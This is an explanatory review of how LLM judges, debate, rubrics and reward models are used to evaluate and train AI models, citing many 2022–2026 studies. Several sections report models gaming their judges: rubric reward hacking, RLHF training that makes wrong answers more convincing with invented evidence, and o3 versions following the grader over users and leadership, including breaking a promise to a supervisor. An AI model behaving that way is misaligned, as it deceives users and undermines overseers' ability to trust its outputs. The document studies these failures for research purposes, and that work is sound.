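A factor of 2 means that 500 labels give as precise an estimate as 1,000 would without the judge. The main theorem is that ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most 2, if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. No other method of correcting the bias can do better if the developer samples answers at random and wants an estimate that is right on average whatever the judge's faults.

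To see where the limit comes from, suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge's verdicts are also right on 90. The judge is most useful if it catches all ten wrong answers and makes its ten mistakes by rejecting good ones. Its 80 approvals are then all correct, but only half of its 20 rejections are. Experts still have to find out how many of the rejected answers are wrong. That uncertainty leaves 56% of the original variance, so the developer needs about 560 labels instead of 1,000. If the judge and the model were both right 99% of the time, the developer would need about 505.

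That is the best case. A judge that approves everything is also right on 90 of the 100 answers but saves no labels. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge is useful. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on exam questions and MT-Bench, right-or-wrong verdicts almost always saved less than half of the labels. The exception was when leading models judged a much weaker one.

The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Where judging is easier, a judge can save more. In a more general version, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit from 2 to 4. The theorem is also about a model's average score, so it doesn't limit how well a judge can choose between two answers.

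A weak judge can still rank models well. In one simulation, a judge that was right only 60% of the time put ten models in nearly the correct order because its mistakes were random. But a developer needs some true labels to tell random mistakes from systematic ones. When no available expert can check the work, the developer has no true labels and therefore nothing to correct the judge with.

### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

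A judge that can't verify a solution may still be able to test whether it is useful. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, applied this idea to research-level mathematics. A model receives a hard question, a proposed solution, and a related question with a known answer. It tries to answer the related question, using the proposed solution as an example. The solution's score is the share of attempts that succeed.

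One of the hard questions requires counting sets called left cells in an algebraic structure known as D₈. The correct answer is 11,504. One wrong solution gets 170 by treating left cells as a different kind of object. A model that copies this mistake will probably also get the related question wrong, which asks for the number of left cells in a structure called E₇.

Son and colleagues collected 70 original problems from university mathematicians. Each problem had ten solutions, one by an expert and nine by AI models, and five of the ten were correct. Four models scored the solutions in two ways, by usefulness and directly on a scale from 1 to 10, using 64 runs for each method.

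| Model | Top choice correct, direct judging | Top choice correct, usefulness | Expert's solution beats the average wrong one, direct judging | Expert's solution beats the average wrong one, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 63% | 73% | 67% | 81% |
| Qwen3 30B | 61% | 76% | 47% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 76% | 49% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72% | 75% | 53% | 74% |

Selecting by usefulness found a correct solution more often with all four models, although with only 70 problems the smallest gain could be luck. Three of the four direct judges did no better than chance at scoring an expert's correct solution above the average wrong one. Son and colleagues think this is because experts write tersely, while judges give too much credit for length and conventional formatting.

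Of 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS 120B had rated above average when judging directly but below average by usefulness, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need and 69% contained incorrect reasoning. A solution with hidden gaps can look convincing but give little help with solving another problem.

The two Qwen judges also gave most solutions direct scores close to the maximum of 10, and both scored more than half of the wrong solutions above their own average for the problem. Scoring by usefulness put only 8 to 14% of wrong solutions above average. The GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale, so the crowding near the top depends on the model, and a developer can test for it.

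The method works only when the related questions are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. On easier, contest-level problems, direct judging by GPT-OSS 20B picked a correct solution 94% of the time, while judging by usefulness did so only 86% of the time, probably because the model could solve the related questions whatever example it saw. If the related questions are too hard, the model will fail them whatever example it sees.

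Someone also has to write these questions and know their answers. The mathematicians received about $600 for each problem with its related questions and solutions. AI-written questions also gave promising results, but in that test other models rather than experts decided which solutions were correct.

### How trained judges age

Developers often train a small model to judge, using answers from the models available at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how these judges cope with answers from newer models. They trained three open models as judges on pairs of answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. Each pair contained one correct and one wrong answer from the same model. The older answer-writing models solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones solved 42 to 50%.

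A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Judges trained on the older models' answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer models' answers to the same problems. The best of these judges fell from 71% to 65%.

Aging doesn't account for all of this drop. Before any training, the same three models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the newer answers, so newer models' mistakes seem to be harder to spot. Retraining gives better evidence of aging. Judges trained on the newer answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on those answers than judges trained on the older ones, and lost at most 3.3 points on the older answers. The drops and gains were smaller on a broader set of exam questions.

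Nearly all the judges also did worse on problems that had not appeared in their training, in one case by 10 points.

Regularly retraining the judge is a reasonable remedy when developers know which answers are correct, as they do for olympiad problems. Retraining is much harder for work that nobody can check, and there a judge could fall behind the models it evaluates without anyone noticing.

### Debate between models

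In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a judge who could not have found a flaw would recognize it once a rival model pointed it out.

In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but helped less reliably when the judge had all the information. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

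In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and roughly half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic. In the main test, 41% of people chose the correct statement before the debate and 58% chose it afterward. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

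The low starting point exaggerates the benefit, because people who guessed again would have risen from 41% to about 50%. But another group, who read the debates before discussing them, improved from 52% to 63%, so the debates probably did help. The discussion added nothing, whereas combining people's separate verdicts in a vote weighted by their confidence raised the accuracy of groups from 46% to 65%.

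Debate did not reliably help model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 72% to 48%. GPT-5.2 could already answer most of the questions, so its improvement is weak evidence about judging work beyond its own ability.

Weak judges may struggle to evaluate an argument between two skilled debaters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This format did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges, but 2.8 to 3.7% worse with stronger ones. Two models that are trying to agree may also settle on a mistake they share, a risk that debate is meant to reduce.

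Debate can also help a judge train a model more capable than the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, using as judge a smaller model that could solve 67% of the problems. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the judge saw only the solutions, and at 74.7% when a critic argued against each solution. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

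Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors properly.

### A single written critique

Most of the benefit of a debate may come from the first objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to decide whether a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual puzzles were correct. In one pairing, the stronger model solved 63% of the puzzles and the judge solved 13%, so the judge could seldom have produced the work itself.

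In the baseline, the judge read the answer and its author's defense of it. Adding a critic, who could agree or disagree, raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers.

Where the critic helped, further argument rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. The critic helped mainly by reducing the number of wrong answers that judges accepted. For example, a critic can name an input on which a program fails, and a judge who could not have written the program can still check that input.

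A critic did not help when it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked less themselves when they had a critic. In a sample of one judge's correct verdicts, reviewers found signs of independent checking in 67 to 82% of those made without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% of those made with one. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

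These results fit earlier studies from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques sometimes described problems that did not exist. All of this work is about finding errors. A critique might also help a judge choose between two excellent essays by pointing out a difference that matters, but Elasky and colleagues did not test open-ended work.

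### Checking whether verdicts are consistent

A developer can find some of a judge's mistakes without a critic or a known answer. If a judge sees the same two answers in both orders and picks the first one each time, one of its verdicts must be wrong, provided one answer is better. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one verdict must be wrong.

If a judge changes its pick in 20% of pairs when the answers swap places, at least 10% of its verdicts must be wrong, leaving aside true ties. Requiring the correct verdict in both orders, as Singh and colleagues did, also exposes weak judges. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B passed this test on only 28 to 31% of pairs, barely above the 25% expected from coin tosses.

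Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence. Son and colleagues had the two GPT-OSS models judge the mathematical solutions using three differently worded sets of instructions. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. But under the standard instructions, the same judges scored a correct solution above an incorrect one only about 70% of the time.

### Proofs that a computer can check

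In mathematics, a computer can often settle whether a proof is correct. The author writes each step in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a program checks that the step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. The program doesn't need to be able to find a proof, and checking one is far easier, so Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't apply.

Judges that can evaluate work they could not have produced can save experts a great deal of work. Son and colleagues cite two researchers who used ChatGPT to help prove a result in 2025. The researchers reported that about 80% of its arguments were incorrect, and they had to sort the good arguments from the bad themselves.

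By late 2026, AI systems were solving famous problems with proofs that the proof checker Lean could verify, so mathematicians didn't have to rely on anyone's impression of whether the arguments were valid. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. The proof came with a version for Lean, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, the company released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a problem about the geometry of optimization, which also passed Lean's check.

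Mathematicians who use a proof checker still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Programmers face a similar problem with automatic tests. Elasky and colleagues found that debates about one set of coding tasks exposed tests that did not match the written instructions, so a correct program could fail them.

Lean also accepts trivial theorems and famous ones alike. It took a complexity theorist, Dana Moshkovitz, to recognize that the Unique Games proof introduces a completely new construction. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), counts the Hirsch conjecture as one of the two big open problems in the field. Both judgments concern what matters to mathematicians, which a proof checker does not measure.

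Checking whether an output is correct also doesn't measure how clear it is. Two correct proofs of a theorem will both pass the check, even if one explains why the theorem is true and the other runs to thousands of lines that are hard to follow. Choosing the better proof still requires a judge who can understand both.

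## What happens when AI systems are trained on a judge's rankings

During training, the developer adjusts the model toward the judge's favorite answers hundreds or thousands of times, so the answers change to suit the judge, including any mistaken preferences. In a contest, a mistaken preference changes only who wins a few medals, because the entries already exist when the judge sees them.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers end with a confident summary that adds nothing, and the judge ranks these answers slightly too high. If each round of training doubles the odds that the model writes such a summary, 18% of answers will have one after one round, 78% after five and 99% after ten. The same preference would do a user very little harm in a single choice between similar answers. Landesberg's measurements of best-of-n selection don't show this growth, because they cover one choice by a fixed judge.

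### Rising scores and falling quality

Reward over-optimization means training a model so hard against an imperfect judge that its outputs get worse while the judge's scores for them keep rising. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as the true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them as judges, both for best-of-n selection and for training a language model.

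The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller judge's score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the true gain followed a simple formula:

gain = d · (a − b·d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the judge, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n selection, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when the judge picks the best of about 150 answers and drops to 0.75 when it picks the best of 22,000.

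Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger judges and more labels raised the peak. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happened mainly because training produced answers unlike those the judge had learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the judge's training examples, the judge keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise like that in the earlier competition examples can't explain the fall, because it makes the top scores too high but a higher score still means higher expected quality.

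Developers can respond by collecting fresh judgments on the model's new answers and retraining the judge. More judgments help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the gain in true quality when quality follows a bell curve:

largest possible gain = σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality across answers, M is the number of comparisons available to train the judge, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the question. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), moving further from the original model can't raise the limit, but it can still lead to over-optimization. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 37%.

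In experiments over that range, the highest true score from best-of-n selection closely followed the predicted curve, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. As in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a large reward model supplied the "true" scores, so neither study measured how a judge's labels differ from what people want.

### Why errors about the best answers matter most

The conclusion that Zhang and colleagues reached about errors at the top rests on a theorem about a common way of training, which maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The ideal result of this training is

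new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

A small β weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder toward high scores. With β = 0.01, an answer that scores 1.00 gets 2.7 times as much extra weight as one that scores 0.99 and about 22,000 times as much as one that scores 0.90, so answers with middling scores practically disappear.

The theorem measures an answer's true quality by its percentile among the original model's answers, from 0 to 1. The judge may put answers in the wrong order, but its scores must be spread evenly over the same range. The trained model's average percentile is then

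∫ q(u) · exp(u/β) du / ( β · (exp(1/β) − 1) )

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and q(u) is the true percentile of the answer that the judge scores u. With β = 0.01, the trained model's answers get an average score of 0.99, whatever mistakes the judge makes. Their true quality depends on where the mistakes are:

- If the judge is correct, q(u) = u and the average percentile is 0.99.
- If the judge reverses the order of the top tenth, an answer with a score of u in that range has a true percentile of 1.9 − u. The average is 1.9 − 0.99, or 0.91.
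- If the judge reverses the bottom tenth, the average is still 0.99, because the trained model almost never writes an answer that the judge scores below 0.1.

The trained model moves equally far from the original in all three cases, about as far as best-of-100 selection would. The same number of mistakes therefore lowers the result by eight percentile points when they are at the top of the ranking but has no effect when they are at the bottom. Zhang and colleagues also found that a judge that ranks only the top tenth correctly can guide training almost as well as a perfect one, if the optimization is strong enough.

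This result supports the concern about close rankings, but the damage it describes is mild, because users would get very good answers instead of the best ones. However strong the training, a judge that reverses the order of the top tenth of answers can't lower the average below the 90th percentile, while the original model's average is the 50th.

### Errors that lift bad answers to the top

The theorem assumes that a judge's score depends only on an answer's true quality. Under that assumption, a judge that ranks only the top tenth of answers in reverse order still scores bad answers below excellent ones. Real judges also respond to length, tone and formatting, which can be as appealing in a bad answer as in an excellent one.

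Suppose instead that one in 1,000 of the original model's answers contains a trick that earns a perfect score from the judge, although the true percentile of these answers is only 0.10. The judge scores all other answers correctly. The table shows the trained model's average percentile.

| β (smaller means a stronger push) | Correct judge | Top tenth reversed | Rare trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
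| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

At first, the trick does no more harm than the reversed top tenth. As the model is optimized harder for the judge's rankings, the trick comes to dominate its answers, and their quality falls far below the starting level. The judge would look excellent in an ordinary test, because a random sample of 200 original answers has an 82% chance of containing no example of the trick.

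Training can raise a model's score without making its outputs better. Whether a penalty for moving away from the original model prevents this depends on how often the judge makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if very large errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty can keep improving true quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are more common, a model can reach any score while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they tested did not seem to have heavy-tailed errors, but they warn that future ones might.

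*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained on a judge's scores learned to write poor answers that stronger judges rated as excellent. On a public creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated the small model's answers above those of a much more capable Google model about 90% of the time.

The judge in that case reasoned before giving a score. Training with judges that scored answers without reasoning led to the familiar pattern in which scores rose while quality fell. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with a larger judge on a fixed set of answers. Developers therefore can't rely on a fixed test to show how a judge will perform in training.

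### Rubrics that separate great answers

Zhang and colleagues tried to judge the best answers more reliably by writing better rubrics. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric for each question without seeing any answers. The method then scored answers from strong models, took the two highest-scoring ones, and asked a model what distinguished them. It added that difference to the rubric and repeated the process.

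Two great answers to a question about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. A new criterion required the answer to recommend urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one did.

They used the rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, then compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model.

| Training method | Win rate, general questions | Win rate, health questions |
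|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| Rubric refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| Rubric refined with one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Rubric refined with four varied pairs of great answers | 39.7% | 34.4% |
| Imitating strong answers, no judge | 35.9% | 25.8% |

Great answers produced better rubrics than good ones, as the theory predicts. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the initial rubrics and picked the winners, so part of the improvement could reflect its preferences. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria curated by experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351, which suggests at least some of the improvement was real.

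The experiment doesn't prove that ranking the best answers more accurately caused the improvement. The great answers came from a stronger model than the good ones, so they may have added better medical knowledge as well as finer distinctions. The last row of the table supports this, since imitating strong answers beat training with the initial rubric.

The rubrics also remained weak at comparing stronger answers. The initial rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference on 40% of these pairs, and the best refined ones on 49%, with ties counted as errors. For pairs of weaker answers, the figures were 66% and 70%. In longer training runs, the refined rubrics delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it.

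### Gains that other judges reject

A rubric can fail because the model applying it makes mistakes, or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by having three leading models recheck the answers during training.

One model was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the checker and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a three-model panel on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. The difference between the checkers became much larger during training. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met early in training, and 65% by the end. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

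The checkers made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted on-topic content that did not meet the exact requirement.

The rubrics still had problems even with a better checker. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so the model could raise its score by adding material.

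Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *From Refuse to Richness*. When they rewarded a small Qwen model only for covering the points in a rubric, its coverage score rose from 0.46 to 0.55, but the share of answers in which every sentence had support fell from 21% to 10%. The average number of factual sentences more than doubled. When they rewarded only well-supported answers, the share of fully supported answers rose to 41%, but coverage fell to 0.33 because the model had learned to write less. Combining both rewards with a small bonus for relevance improved both coverage and support, though each improved less than when rewarded alone.

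*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another problem with adding up criteria. An answer can miss the most important criterion and make up the lost points on easier ones. The earlier medical rubric, for example, gives 5 points for the diagnosis, 4 for recognizing an emergency and 1 for the treatment. Adding ten easy criteria worth 1 point each brings the total to 20. An answer that gets only the diagnosis wrong then scores 15/20, or 0.75. An answer that gets the diagnosis and the emergency right but misses the treatment and five of the easy criteria scores 14/20, or 0.70.

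Researchers have proposed several ways to limit this exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes a fixed set of criteria harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faults in the rubric before training. For testing such methods, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge to see when a model began to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

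Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the trained model answer questions while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. With the weak checker, this likelihood stopped rising at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the checker's scores kept rising. A developer could use this signal to stop training early, but not to find out what the rubric left out.

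### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on signals based on human judgment makes answers better or only more convincing. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, after training |
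|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of correct outputs barely changed, but the model defended its wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the tests people wrote to check them.

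However, a later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer reliably. The reward models did not see the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

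The critics repeated one version of the question task with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and correctness no longer fell as the reward model's scores rose. When they restored the missing-information problems but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as scores rose. They did not repeat the human tests or retrain a model on the programming task, where the code also cut off about a third of the problems.

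The original human results are still evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the judge can't check them, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training does this when both the judge and the model have the information they need. This fits the earlier finding that model judges overlooked errors when they couldn't see the source text.

### Following the grader instead of the user

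A model may also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training, before any safety training.

The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish.

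| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended much more on the grader's supposed preferences. It had already broken the promise nearly as often before, so the documents did not make it less honest. But it became much more honest when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, even though they also described leaders who cared more about finishing the task.

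The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and even an invented European law. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. The researchers checked whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and none accounted for the trend.

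These were unfinished versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the released o3. They do show a limit to what better ranking can do. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers will produce the same answers, so even a perfect judge would rank them equally. The models would differ only when the grader was wrong or absent.

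Asking a model which preference it would follow may not reveal the difference either. In one example from the study, a model chose the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.
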